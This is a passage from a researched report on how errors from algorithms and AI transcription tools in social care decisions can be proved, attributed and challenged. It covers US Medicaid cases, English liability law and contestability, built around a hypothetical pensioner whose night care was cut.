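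The state agreed that year to develop a new system with the people affected. By 2024 it had still not done so to the plaintiffs' satisfaction, and the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps to carry out its orders, to speed up the work. According to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the ACLU of Idaho's history of the case, Idaho had yet to introduce a fair system 13 years after it changed the formula. Without the early order against cuts, people would have spent years on the lower budgets while they waited.

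### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

In November 2023, the families of two patients sued UnitedHealth, a private insurer, in the best-known American case about a predictive care tool. UnitedHealth runs Medicare Advantage plans, which provide government-funded health insurance, mainly for older people. A company it owned used a program called nH Predict, which compared a patient with records of earlier patients to estimate how long the patient would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation unit after leaving hospital.

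The families allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying for care based on these estimates, even when patients' doctors said they still needed it. UnitedHealth says that the tool guides staff and does not make coverage decisions. Journalists at STAT, a health news site, had reported similar problems from company documents and an employee's tip. The Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI*, a prize citation for their series, describes the journalists' findings that the algorithm was flawed and that the insurer used it inappropriately, but a court has to reach its own findings.

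In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. The insurer had said in its plan documents that doctors and other clinical staff would make coverage decisions, so the families could argue that it broke this promise by letting software decide. The judge did not rule on whether the insurer had let software decide or whether nH Predict was accurate. Someone whose council had never promised that a person would decide could not use this argument.

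The complaint also alleges that the tool has an error rate of over 90 per cent, because patients win more than 90 per cent of appeals against refusals. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't establish the tool's overall error rate, because only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal, according to the same complaint. If an insurer refuses 10,000 claims, 20 patients appeal and 18 of them win, the success rate is 90 per cent, but nobody has examined the other 9,980 refusals, so the proportion of them that were wrong is unknown.

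As with the Australian reviews, the people who appeal are not typical, and some may win on new medical evidence. Some of the sickest patients never complete an appeal. A hospital executive told Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters, that people with about three months to live faced an appeals process lasting up to two and a half years. Measuring the tool's error rate would require reviewing a random sample of all refusals, including those that nobody disputed.

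Regulators acted before the courts did. In Marketplace's *When a senior is ill, can an algorithm decide length of care?*, Ross said that the federal Medicare agency had told insurers they could not rely solely on their own algorithms and must involve a person. That person may still approve any recommendation from the software, so the rule alone does not ensure that a family learns why the care stopped.

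### Why these errors could be proved

The Arkansas and Idaho cuts were easier to notice because they affected many people at about the same time. Dobbs knew that her disability had not changed, but an assessor's mistake could have explained one person's cut. When hundreds of others complained soon after the state changed its method, the new method was clearly the likely cause. The people affected also had free lawyers. De Liban told the court that exposing the error in Jacobs's case had taken hundreds of hours and thousands of dollars, which is more than almost anyone on Medicaid could pay.

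Those lawyers could then use the court to get information the state had withheld. Courthouse News quotes one of the Idaho lawyers as saying that officials refused to show anyone the formula before the lawsuit. Disclosure would have achieved less without people who could interpret it. The Arkansas algorithm filled about 20 printed pages, and its inventor was needed to show that Jacobs was in the wrong group. He could do this because the same rules always assigned the same answers to the same group.

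Joan has none of these advantages when an AI transcription tool writes "washes independently" or leaves out what she said about her nights. Suppose the tool makes a serious error in 5 per cent of her council's 2,000 assessments a year, affecting 100 people. One loses help with washing, another is recorded as living with a son who moved out, and a third never reads the summary. Their care changes on different dates and for different stated reasons, so even if they met, they might not realise that they had the same problem.

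A lawyer would also find her case hard to take on. She lost £40 a week over washing, or £2,080 a year, which is far less than a trial would cost. No shared formula exists that a court could strike down for all 100 people, so each of them would have to prove what they told their own social worker.

An expert could not do for Joan what Fries did for Jacobs, because full access to the language model would not reveal what Joan said in her living room. The expert would need the recording and the original draft. If the council has deleted them, a court order to disclose everything it holds would produce only the signed record Joan is disputing.

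## Who is responsible when AI contributed to the error?

Suppose Joan falls and breaks her hip on her way to the toilet, three weeks after the council ends her night visits. Her family will ask who was responsible. That question has four meanings, and each can have a different answer.

| Meaning | In Joan's case |
|---|---|
| Who caused the error? | The AI transcription tool left her nights out of the draft, and the social worker and manager didn't notice |
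| Who is to blame? | Perhaps the head of service, who raised caseloads after buying the tool and never tested its drafts |
| Who has to explain and correct it? | The council, because it made the decision |
| Who has to pay? | The council or its insurer, if Joan has a legal claim; otherwise Joan and her daughter bear the cost |

Software can cause an error, but blaming it achieves nothing, because it has no duties and cannot decide to be more careful. The social worker helped to cause this error, but is to blame only if they had a fair chance to catch it. The council has to put Joan's care right even if everyone there acted reasonably.

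In Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), the lawyer James Arrowsmith uses a policing case as a warning to social care. In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police wrote an intelligence report about supporters of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv, and a safety group then barred them from a match at Aston Villa. The report cited an earlier match against West Ham that Microsoft Copilot had invented and officers had failed to check. The chief constable, who had to explain the error, first told MPs that the force had not used AI. He later corrected this, named Copilot as the source, and retired in January 2026. The report contained other mistakes, so the supporters might have been barred even without the invented match.

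### Why is it hard to find someone to blame?

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what they contributed, and by whether ignorance or pressure excused them. He argued that blaming whoever is at the top ignores what that person could have known or controlled, and that blaming the whole organisation gives nobody in particular a reason to act differently. In Joan's case, the officials to judge would include the one who bought the tool, who never met Joan but could have asked the supplier for error rates more easily than her social worker could.

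Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, argued in 1996 that computers make it harder to hold anyone accountable. Besides the problem of many hands, where responsibility is spread across many people, she identified three barriers. People treat bugs as a fact of life, so they stop asking whether someone should have prevented them. They also blame the computer. And software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for the harm those products cause. A council that tells Joan "all AI makes mistakes" is treating the error as a fact of life, although the council chose the tool and decided how to check it.

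Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". It is fair to blame someone only if they knew enough about what would happen and had enough control over it. Neither the maker nor the user of a learning machine can predict everything it will do, so some of the harm it causes may be nobody's fault.

This argument is weaker for care software than it first appears. A rules-based algorithm leaves no such gap, because people wrote the rules. Nobody could have predicted that an AI transcription tool would leave out Joan's nights, but anyone who tested it could have predicted that it would leave out important facts about some people. Managers who use it without a reliable check are to blame for the result, even though they couldn't know whom it would hurt. A gap remains if the council tested the tool properly, gave staff time to check its output, and a rare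 error still got through. In that case, perhaps nobody is to blame, but the council should still correct the error.

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can be wrongly blamed for an error, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Public accounts of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 focused on the operators' mistakes, although confusing displays and automation had contributed.

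Joan's social worker had more control than those operators. The social worker had met Joan, had no emergency to deal with, and could have rewritten every word of the draft. Elish's idea fits better if the council has already given social workers other work to fill the time the tool was meant to save. If the council allows only the hour and a half that a write-up took in Swindon's trial, a social worker who spends another hour comparing the draft with the recording will fall behind, yet the council still expects them to answer for the check.

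Blame does not always fall on the most junior person, as the chief constable's retirement shows. But that case had attracted national attention and a parliamentary inquiry, and a pensioner's loss of night visits is unlikely to attract either.

### Does the council's legal responsibility close the gap?

A public lawyer might reply that there is no gap in responsibility. The Care Act requires the council to assess Joan and meet her needs, and the council ended her night visits, whoever typed the summary. The council can pay an outside organisation to carry out assessments, but section 79 of the Act treats that organisation's actions as the council's own. The council can't pass its duties to software either, because software isn't a legal person.

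This is a good answer to who must explain and correct the error, whichever person or product was at fault. The government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* similarly treats clear roles and routes to challenge decisions as part of accountability in the public sector.

The council's legal responsibility is a much less complete answer to the other questions. The council may be unable to explain the error, because the supplier holds the logs and only the model's developer knows what changed in the latest version. The council can also apologise to Joan and then discipline the social worker, so its legal responsibility does not prevent a moral crumple zone. An unlawful decision does not automatically entitle Joan to damages. If the council pays, the money comes from the public, as it did in the Robodebt settlements, and the people who chose the system may lose nothing.

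### What each party in England has to do

The government's main guidance on these duties is the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), issued with the Department of Health and Social Care on 20 November. It is mainly for councils, but its principles also apply to other organisations that provide social care, and there is a separate quick guide for practitioners. According to the Department of Health and Social Care, the guidance covers governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker at the Department for Education, said at its launch that organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use".

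Her statement gives the employer more of the responsibility than social workers have tended to assume. The guidance is non-statutory, so it does not give Joan a new right to sue, but she could use it as evidence of what a careful council would have done.

**Social workers.** Social Work England's professional standards make social workers accountable for their decisions and the quality of their practice. The regulator can warn them, restrict or suspend their registration, or remove them from the register. Its *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice* describes a debate about whether detailed guidance on AI might contradict this personal accountability. A lack of detailed guidance seems at least as serious a concern. If a rule required social workers to compare every AI draft with the recording, those who did so could show that they had met it. Without such a rule, they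 find out whether they checked enough only after something has gone wrong.

Social Work England's *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice* (2025), a literature review, recommends that employers, developers, social workers and people with experience of social work share the task of making AI responsible, from design to evaluation. Of these, only social workers can lose their registration over an error. In Scotland, *Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026), from the care workforce regulator SSSC, tells staff: "AI is not responsible for your actions and decisions, you are." This rightly warns staff against blaming the computer, but it could lead a care worker to think that the employer who chose the tool is not responsible for what it does.

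**Care providers.** Suppose the social worker's record was correct, but the home care company used generative AI to write its own plan, which left out Joan's nights. The company would answer to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates care providers in England. *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, published by CQC, explains that the regulator does not assess or approve particular technologies. Instead, CQC applies its ordinary regulations, including those on safe care and good governance, and expects providers to have "clear mechanisms for addressing issues or harm caused by AI". CQC also acknowledges that accountability and liability can be unclear when things go wrong.

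The good governance regulation requires an accurate and complete record for each person, so the company could breach it whether a carer or a language model made the mistake. If a breach of the safe care regulation causes avoidable harm, CQC can prosecute. CQC does not settle individual complaints, so Joan would take hers to the Ombudsman. If the council had arranged the care, the Ombudsman would normally treat the company's fault as the council's.

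Providers find the position confusing. *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* (Lepone, 2026) describes a survey of 26 care leaders, most of whom used AI every day. They named unclear governance requirements as the greatest obstacle to adopting AI successfully, and many had written their own policies. The sample is too small to represent the sector, but the respondents felt fairly confident with AI, so inexperience probably doesn't explain their confusion.

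**Software suppliers and model developers.** No care regulator supervises the company that sells the transcription tool. Data protection law gives the company some duties when it handles records for the council, but its other responsibilities depend largely on its contract. In Scotland, *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace, 2026) says health and care organisations must fully consider liability when agreeing contracts with suppliers.

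The developer of the underlying language model is even further removed from Joan's case. It has a contract with the supplier but usually none with the council, and it knows nothing about Joan. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* points out that long supply chains like this make it harder to identify which company is liable for a loss.

### Obstacles to compensation

An ombudsman may recommend a modest payment, but a broken hip could cost Joan far more. The fullest account of legal claims for harm caused by AI is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement by barristers, solicitors and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. The taskforce concluded that existing English law can deal with most claims about AI without a special statute. It published the final version on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT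 legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement does not bind the courts, but judges are likely to take it seriously.

Joan would normally sue the council, not the social worker. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains that nobody can be vicariously liable for AI itself, because it is not a legal person, but an employer can be liable for an employee who used it wrongfully. If the social worker was negligent in signing the draft, the council would usually have to pay.

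That assumes the council owed Joan a duty of care. The courts do not infer one simply from a council's statutory powers and duties. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected a claim against Poole council by two children whose neighbours had harassed them for years. It held that the council's child protection functions did not by themselves create a duty of care, and that the council had not otherwise taken on responsibility for protecting the children. Joan's case is stronger, because the council had been sending someone every night and she relied on it. But the council would reply that she is really challenging a decision about how to use its resources, and should have applied for judicial review.

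The taskforce also considered "non-delegable" duties, which an organisation cannot escape by using a contractor. In its example, an NHS trust uses another company's diagnostic tool, which has a fault that harms a patient. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* reports that the trust could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. It is less clear whether a council owes such a duty when it assesses someone at home. The courts have mostly recognised these duties where an organisation has a vulnerable person in its care, such as a hospital patient or a pupil in a lesson.

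Two other types of claim don't depend on negligence. A serious failure of care can breach the right to respect for private life. In 2002 the High Court awarded £10,000 to a severely disabled woman and her husband because Enfield council had left them for about 20 months in a house where she could not reach the toilet by herself. Joan could also claim compensation under data protection law, including for distress, if the council broke the rules on accurate records and this harmed her. She would not have to sue the software company for either type of claim.

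Joan normally has to prove that she would not have been injured without the council's fault. She used to have two visits a night, but she gets up two or three times. If the carer used to come at midnight and four o'clock and Joan fell at two, the council could argue that she would have fallen even with the visits. It could also argue that, even with an accurate record, it would have replaced the carer with a commode.

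When several causes acted together, the courts sometimes require only that the fault made a "material contribution" to the harm. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) lists this test among the subjects the taskforce expanded in its final statement. The test has mainly helped people whose illness built up over time, such as workers who breathed in dust. It might therefore help someone who developed a pressure sore over weeks of poor care more than it helps Joan, who had a single fall.

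To claim against the supplier, she would also have to show that its tool caused the error, and general statistics are unlikely to be enough. One medical comparison found hallucinations in 31 per cent of AI notes and 20 per cent of doctors' own notes. If the tool only ever added errors and never prevented one, the share of faulty AI notes that a person would have got right is:

(31 − 20) ÷ 31 ≈ 0.35

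A civil court requires a claim to be more likely than not, meaning a probability above 0.5. Joan would lose on these figures alone, so she would need the recording and the unedited draft.

**Claims against the supplier.** The amount of human checking also affects this claim. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports the taskforce's view that developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems do without human input. A supplier that tells every council to check its drafts can therefore argue that the social worker was the safeguard. The check is meant to protect Joan from errors in the supplier's product, but it also weakens her claim against the supplier.

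The developer of a general-purpose model has an even better defence. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026) reports that such developers will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain. Joan could reply that everyone in the industry knows language models leave things out and make things up. The developer would say it could not have foreseen a council ending someone's night care based on an unchecked summary.

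If Joan sues only the council, the council may want the supplier to pay part of the compensation. Software contracts often limit the supplier's liability, for example to one year's fees. Under that limit, a council that pays £60,000 a year for the tool and owes Joan £150,000 might recover only £60,000, even if the tool caused the entire error. It would have to pay the other £90,000 itself. The limit matters mainly to the council, because Joan never agreed to it and a company cannot use a contract to limit its liability for injuries caused by its negligence. The council can negotiate the limit only before it buys the tool.

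English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer was working properly. The presumption became notorious after the Post Office scandal. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many because faulty accounting software called Horizon showed money missing. Few of them could have obtained evidence of a fault, because the Post Office and its supplier held it.

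From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on the presumption. The call covered only criminal cases, so a reform limited to those cases would not change the rule in Joan's civil claim.

The presumption should matter less for an AI summary than it did for Horizon. If the supplier's log shows a 35-minute recording on 3 June, a court may presume that the log is right. But a language model can work as its developer intended and still leave out Joan's nights, so proving that the software was working doesn't prove that the summary was accurate. Her lawyer should be ready to explain this difference, because a judge used to bank records and speed cameras may not expect it.

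### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon make some of these claims easier. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the person shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

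The supplier could not avoid liability just because a social worker also failed to spot the error. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, which might include the developer of the language model. The main limitation for people who draw on care is the kind of harm the directive covers:

| Harm to Joan | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A broken hip | Yes |
| Depression that a doctor has diagnosed | Yes |
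| Fear and indignity at night, without an illness | Not by themselves |
| Paying for a private carer | Not by itself |
| Loss of privacy | Not by itself |
| Discrimination | Not by itself |
| A false statement in the council's records | Not by itself; the rule on corrupted data excludes data used for professional purposes |

If the same faulty summary ended two people's night visits and only one of them fell, only the one who fell could use the directive. Most people who wrongly lose care suffer harms that the directive does not cover. The European Commission proposed a separate law to help people prove that someone was at fault for harm from AI. It could have helped with some discrimination claims, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

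The directive does not apply in England. The closest English law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, also imposes liability without fault, but it was written for physical goods and may not cover software that a council uses online. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, began to review it in 2025.

### Should Joan have to prove that AI was the cause?

When Joan asks the council to correct its record and restore her care, she should only have to show that the decision was wrong or relied on wrong information. The council owes her a proper decision whatever tools it uses. It also has the draft, the logs and the contract with the supplier, while she has only a letter. If she had to prove that AI caused the error, the council could defeat her complaint by deleting the recording on schedule.

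The Ombudsman has already found a council at fault without requiring the person affected to show how errors got into its report. Local Government Lawyer reports that South Tyneside council investigated a carer but did not send him its report before the safeguarding meetings, so he could not correct factual errors in it. The Ombudsman found the council at fault for not sending him the report in time.

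One objection is that councils would have to answer for errors that no reasonable check could have caught. It is fair to make them correct the record and restore care even then, because Joan needs help at night whether or not anyone was careless. She would still have to prove fault to get damages for negligence.

A better objection is that if nobody has to prove AI's part in an error, nobody will look for it. The council might restore Joan's visits, record a mistake by the social worker, and keep using a tool that leaves out what other people need at night. This is a good reason to require the council to investigate, since Joan can't learn about its other assessments from her own complaint. Once she has shown that the record is wrong, the council can compare it with the draft and check for similar errors elsewhere. It also has a financial reason to investigate, because it can't recover any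 money from the supplier without evidence about the tool.

Joan should still be free to use evidence about AI when it helps her, but the social worker may need it more. An employer or regulator deciding whether the social worker was careless should know what the draft contained, what the social worker changed, and how long they had to check it. If the council has deleted the draft, the social worker has only their memory of the visit and the final record, which has their name on it.

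## What would make a challenge more likely to succeed?

Suppose a council uses an AI transcription tool in 1,000 care assessments a year, and 50 of the drafts contain an error serious enough to affect someone's care. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious AI error | 50 |
| Errors the social worker catches before signing | 30 |
| People with an error in their signed record | 20 |
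| People who notice it | 10 |
| People who challenge it | 3 |
| People who get it corrected | 2 |
| Errors that stand | 18 |

The council receives three complaints about these errors, so it might think that 0.3 per cent of its records are wrong. The true figure is 2 per cent. The number of errors that stand depends on how many the social workers catch, and on what happens at each stage afterwards:

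errors that stand = 50 × (1 − share caught) × (1 − share noticed × share challenged × share corrected)

The last three shares multiply, so improving only one of them helps few people:

| Change | Errors corrected after a challenge | Errors that stand |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 18 |
| Every challenge succeeds | 3 | 17 |
| Everyone notices the error | 4 | 16 |
| Twice as many of those who notice it make a challenge | 4 | 16 |
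| All three improvements together | 12 | 8 |
| Social workers catch 40 errors instead of 30 | 1 | 9 |

Checking records more carefully before signing them helps more than any single improvement to the complaints process. But even good checking misses some errors, and the people affected need a way to correct their records.

Researchers use the term "contestability" for how far a system and its surrounding procedure let people dispute a result and get it changed. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) built a framework by analysing 65 responses to draft AI ethics principles that the Australian government published in 2019. Under this framework, a government or organisation first has to decide what people can contest, who can bring a challenge, who is accountable and who reviews challenges. The person affected then has to learn that there is a decision and a way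 to dispute it, get an explanation, and reach a reviewer who can produce a new outcome. The process also has to be accessible, suit its context and comply with the law.

People in the example drop out at several of these steps. However, most of the responses came from universities and companies, so the framework largely reflects the views of people who design or study such systems, few of whom were likely to depend on a care decision.

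### Telling people that AI was used

Some councils already publish this information. Camden Council's *Adult Social Care use of BEAM/Magic Notes* explains that staff record conversations and the tool summarises them using prompts agreed with the council. Bath and North East Somerset Council publishes a list of its AI tools. The government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* recommends that public bodies disclose when AI has produced an output.

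Joan can learn from a web page that her council uses the tool. A line in her decision letter stating that her social worker used it on 3 June would settle the first step in tracing the error. The case system could add this line automatically at almost no cost. But the line would not show her that her nights are missing, so by itself it would probably help few more people notice an error.

People might also never read a letter inviting them to challenge a decision. Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, interviewed 44 people about land and housing around Chennai, India, and Boston, United States. Housing staff near Boston sent letters to applicants they were likely to refuse because of a criminal record, inviting them to respond before the decision was made. Few did, and a deputy director wondered whether the letters had arrived. People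 generally had ten days to answer the housing authority. One worker waited a couple of extra days if the address was a homeless shelter, and used Google Translate for applicants she knew did not speak English, but this help depended on what she happened to know about them.

For Joan, a phone call and a copy to her daughter, with Joan's permission, would be more reliable than a longer letter.

### Showing people the draft

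A more direct method is to show Joan the draft before the social worker signs it. She knows what she said, and correcting a draft doesn't require a complaint. Suppose the same 10 people notice an error at this stage, eight mention it and the social worker corrects seven. Then 13 errors would stand instead of 18.

An omission is easy to overlook, so the social worker should also ask Joan what the draft leaves out, perhaps by going through a normal day and night with her. At ten minutes each, 1,000 of these conversations a year would take about 167 hours. Some people would need Easy Read, an interpreter or someone to read the draft aloud. If a parent asks the social worker to remove an accurate concern about a child, the worker should keep it and record the disagreement. The council shouldn't treat silence as approval, because it could later use Joan's failure to spot the error against her.

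Carers have asked for this kind of access. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 1,102 carers in England, after excluding 25 who failed an attention check. They all read about Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful during an hour-long assessment. Each carer was randomly assigned a version in which the social worker typed notes (358 carers), checked and corrected an AI summary of a recording (378), or used the AI summary without checking it (366).

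The carers then judged the fairness of the process on nine measures. These are the results for six of them, with the percentage who disagreed subtracted from the percentage who agreed:

| The process... | Typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
| Was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
| Gave Alex enough control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |
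| Treated Alex as a person | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| Respected Alex's privacy | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |
| Collected only the minimum information | 18.4 | 8.5 | 15.0 |

Carers' average ratings of checked AI summaries and typed notes did not differ significantly on six of the nine measures. They rated typed notes significantly higher on the other three: privacy, treating Alex as a person, and collecting only the minimum information. They rated unchecked summaries significantly lower than checked ones on every measure except collecting only the minimum information. Ratings still varied widely among people who had read the same story. Which story they read had the largest effect on ratings for treating Alex as a person, but explained only about 11 per cent of the variation in those ratings.

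Even the carers most enthusiastic about AI wrote that they wanted a person to check the notes. Others wanted the person being assessed to receive a copy of the summary and be able to correct it.

The experiment measured whether the process seemed fair, not whether anyone caught more errors. Participants read that the social worker made sure the summary was accurate, which is an unusually good check, since a real social worker might skim it for two minutes. About half the participants cared for someone who had been through an assessment, but only 10 per cent had been assessed themselves. Meers and colleagues do not claim that their online sample represents all carers.

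### Giving reasons that people can check

Joan's letter told her only that the council had reviewed her needs and that the new package met them. If it had said, "We ended your two night visits because your record shows no need for help between 10 pm and 7 am," she could have seen the mistake at once, even if she knew nothing about AI.

This takes the council only a few minutes per letter. Lyons and colleagues found that many respondents thought people need an explanation to challenge a decision, though few described what it should contain. Microsoft suggested in its response that different people need different explanations. Joan needs to know which facts about her led to the cut, whereas an auditor might need to know how the council tested the tool.

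Explanations can also make people trust a bad decision. Karusala and colleagues cite research in which explanations made decisions seem fairer but did not help people question how the process was designed. This is more of a risk if the council uses a language model to write the explanation from the same faulty record, because Joan would receive a fluent account of why she needs no help at night. With each reason, the council should therefore say where the fact came from, such as "you told us this on 3 June" or "your GP wrote this in May", so that she can dispute the source.

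### Keeping the evidence

Marking AI-written text could help a later reader see which sentences the social worker wrote. A general label such as "AI-assisted" will be of little use once nearly every record has one. Marks on individual sentences are more informative, but they can disappear when the worker copies the text into the case system.

An edit history is better evidence. The council would store the unedited draft with the signed version and record who changed which words and when. This would show whether Joan's nights were already missing from the draft. The *Data and AI Ethics Framework* recommends audit trails and suggests that public bodies may keep logs of prompts and outputs. It is guidance on good practice, so it does not show that these records make challenges succeed.

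The edit history could also make social workers feel watched. If managers used the number of edits to measure how carefully workers check drafts, workers could make a few trivial wording changes to every draft. A good draft may need no changes, so the history is more useful for investigating disputes than for ranking staff.

If councils keep the audio, it can show what Joan actually said, but a leak of her voice describing how she uses the toilet would be far more embarrassing than a leak of a short written note. People may also say less if they expect the council to keep every word.

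The carers' survey supports this concern, since the privacy score fell from 52.5 for typed notes to 15.3 for a checked AI summary. But the AI stories added both a recording and a new technology, so the lower score could reflect dislike of the recording, the AI or both. The survey also did not cover whether people would accept a recording that they could use to dispute the result.

One compromise is to let Joan choose whether the council keeps the audio. If she agrees, the council could keep it until her next annual review, restrict who can hear it, give her a copy, and then delete its own unless there is a dispute. If that seems too long, the council could at least count its 30 or 90 days from the decision letter instead of the visit, so that it doesn't delete the recording before she knows her care has changed. If she doesn't want the audio kept, the council shouldn't treat its absence as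 a reason to reject her account.

### Getting help with a challenge

Karusala and colleagues give the best account of why good information isn't enough. They interviewed people seeking help, staff and lawyers who supported them, and officials. None of the services used an algorithm to make decisions. Developers are building algorithms for similar services, so the researchers chose these to understand the existing obstacles first.

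In villages near Chennai, families from the Irula community, an Indigenous group, were applying for the land deeds they needed to build a house. Officials sometimes claimed they had never received an application. Coordinators from a local charity kept dated copies and got officials to sign them at each follow-up meeting, which made that excuse much harder to use. They also went with people who were nervous about speaking to officials, and used requests under India's freedom of information law to find out where an application had got stuck.

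Near Boston, lawyers translated people's stories into arguments that the housing authority would recognise. A tenant facing the loss of housing help might just apologise and promise that the problem won't happen again, while a lawyer would explain that the tenant was getting treatment for anxiety and depression, and describe what the doctor would change. One woman was able to appeal, and won, because a case manager understood the refusal and helped her, though she still did not understand it herself. She said she would not appeal again, because she was an immigrant and did not want to bother anybody.

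This was a small study of housing and land, and it did not compare similar people with and without help, so it can't show how much advocacy raises the chance of success. In the invented example, if an advocate doubled the number of challenges from three to six, there would be about four corrections. The council would also have to look into more mistaken challenges, about ten if 1 per cent of the 980 people with accurate records disputed them.

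Advocates could also help people notice errors, but nobody knows which 20 records are wrong. Spending an hour with each of the 1,000 people would take 1,000 hours. If the council cut care for 100 of them, advocates could start with those people, which would take 100 hours. They would miss people like a man who should have received more care as his health worsened, because his package would not have changed.

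Software may make this work quicker. *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop* (Schmude, Pahr and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface, designed with social counsellors, for understanding and challenging a welfare fraud detection system. A similar tool for care advocates could show a score's inputs or compare two versions of a record, but someone like Joan may still want a person with her.

### Who should review the decision?

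The reviewer needs the power to restore Joan's night visits. If a complaints officer agrees with her but can only pass a note to a budget panel, she has to keep waiting. One response to the Australian principles argued that the people or institutions with the power to fix the problem or provide compensation should be accountable. The Commonwealth Ombudsman has similarly proposed letting Australian officials replace the home care algorithm's result.

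The reviewer should also form a view before seeing the AI output. They could speak to Joan, listen to the recording, read her medical evidence and write down what help she needs at night before opening the AI draft and the signed record. A polished summary should then be less likely to influence them. If each review took two hours, the three challenges in the example would take six hours. Reviewing all 1,000 assessments this way would take 2,000 hours and might use up all the time the tool had saved.

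National Australia Bank, which also responded to the principles, objected that human reviewers can introduce bias and that two reviewers might reach different results. The objection is fair, particularly when a reviewer relies on a general impression of whether Joan deserves help. The council can reduce the problem by having two people review some of the same cases separately and comparing their answers. If nobody could change a decision, outcomes would still be inconsistent, because only some people would have accurate records. In the example, only two of the 20 people with an error get it corrected, and they may well be the ones with confident relatives.

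Delay also affects who persists with a challenge. Kaminski and Urban, two American law professors, looked at existing systems for disputing decisions, including the US law that lets credit card customers hold back a disputed amount while the card company investigates. The equivalent for Joan would be to keep her night visits until the council answers her challenge. The council might pay for care it later decides she doesn't need, but she wouldn't have to risk a fall while she waits.

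### Finding errors that nobody reports

Kaminski and Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, based on the American tradition of due process. They note that US proposals had concentrated on regulating whole systems in advance, and they want this right in addition to such regulation. The invented example supports having both. Ten of the 20 people never notice the error, so a right to complain can't help them unless somebody else finds it. KPMG made a similar point in its response to the Australian principles: "The onus of contest shouldn't rest solely with victims".

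**Sampling records.** The council could choose 100 of the 1,000 signed records at random and compare them with the audio. It would expect to find about two of the 20 remaining errors. The chance of finding none would be roughly:

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

A clean sample would therefore be weak evidence that the records were accurate. With 35-minute recordings, the listening alone would take about 58 hours. The council should also compare the unedited drafts, because this would show how many errors its social workers catch. It also needs a sample of handwritten records to find out whether the tool makes more errors than people do. Handwritten records would be harder to check without a recording, so the council might have to record some of those visits for the test, with people's agreement.

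**Reporting overrides and corrections.** Each council could publish how often staff replaced a system's result, how many people asked for factual corrections, and how many corrections it made. A low override rate is hard to interpret without also checking a sample of decisions for errors. If the sample contains many errors and staff almost never override the tool, their checks have probably failed. Councils should avoid setting a target for overrides, because it could recreate the unspoken limit that staff in Allegheny believed in.

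**Reopening similar cases.** When Joan proves that her night-time needs were left out, the council should check who else might have lost care in the same way. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors. If the same omission affected six of the other 18 people in the example, correcting those six cases would reduce the number of uncorrected errors from 18 to 12.

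If the error came from a rules-based algorithm, the council can correct the rule and recalculate everyone's budget. Errors in AI summaries take more work to correct. Staff could search the transcripts for people who mentioned getting up at night and check whether the signed records include it. If the council has deleted the transcripts, it could contact everyone whose night care it ended that year and ask about their needs. This would also find errors that humans made. Some people would worry that another review could reduce their care even further, so the council should promise not to use it to make cuts.

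At present, the success of a challenge depends largely on the council's willingness to investigate. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. With such a right, an organisation of disabled people could ask the council to examine a template or formula without first finding someone willing to bring a case. The organisation would still need access to enough records to show a pattern.

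### The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard

The UK already has a public register that could help such groups. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which the government published in November 2021, is a template in which public bodies describe how and why they use an algorithmic tool. Central government departments and many of their agencies must use it. The number of published records rose from 59 in May 2025 (Data in Government, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025) to 125 by April 2026 (*Designing transparency for government AI*).

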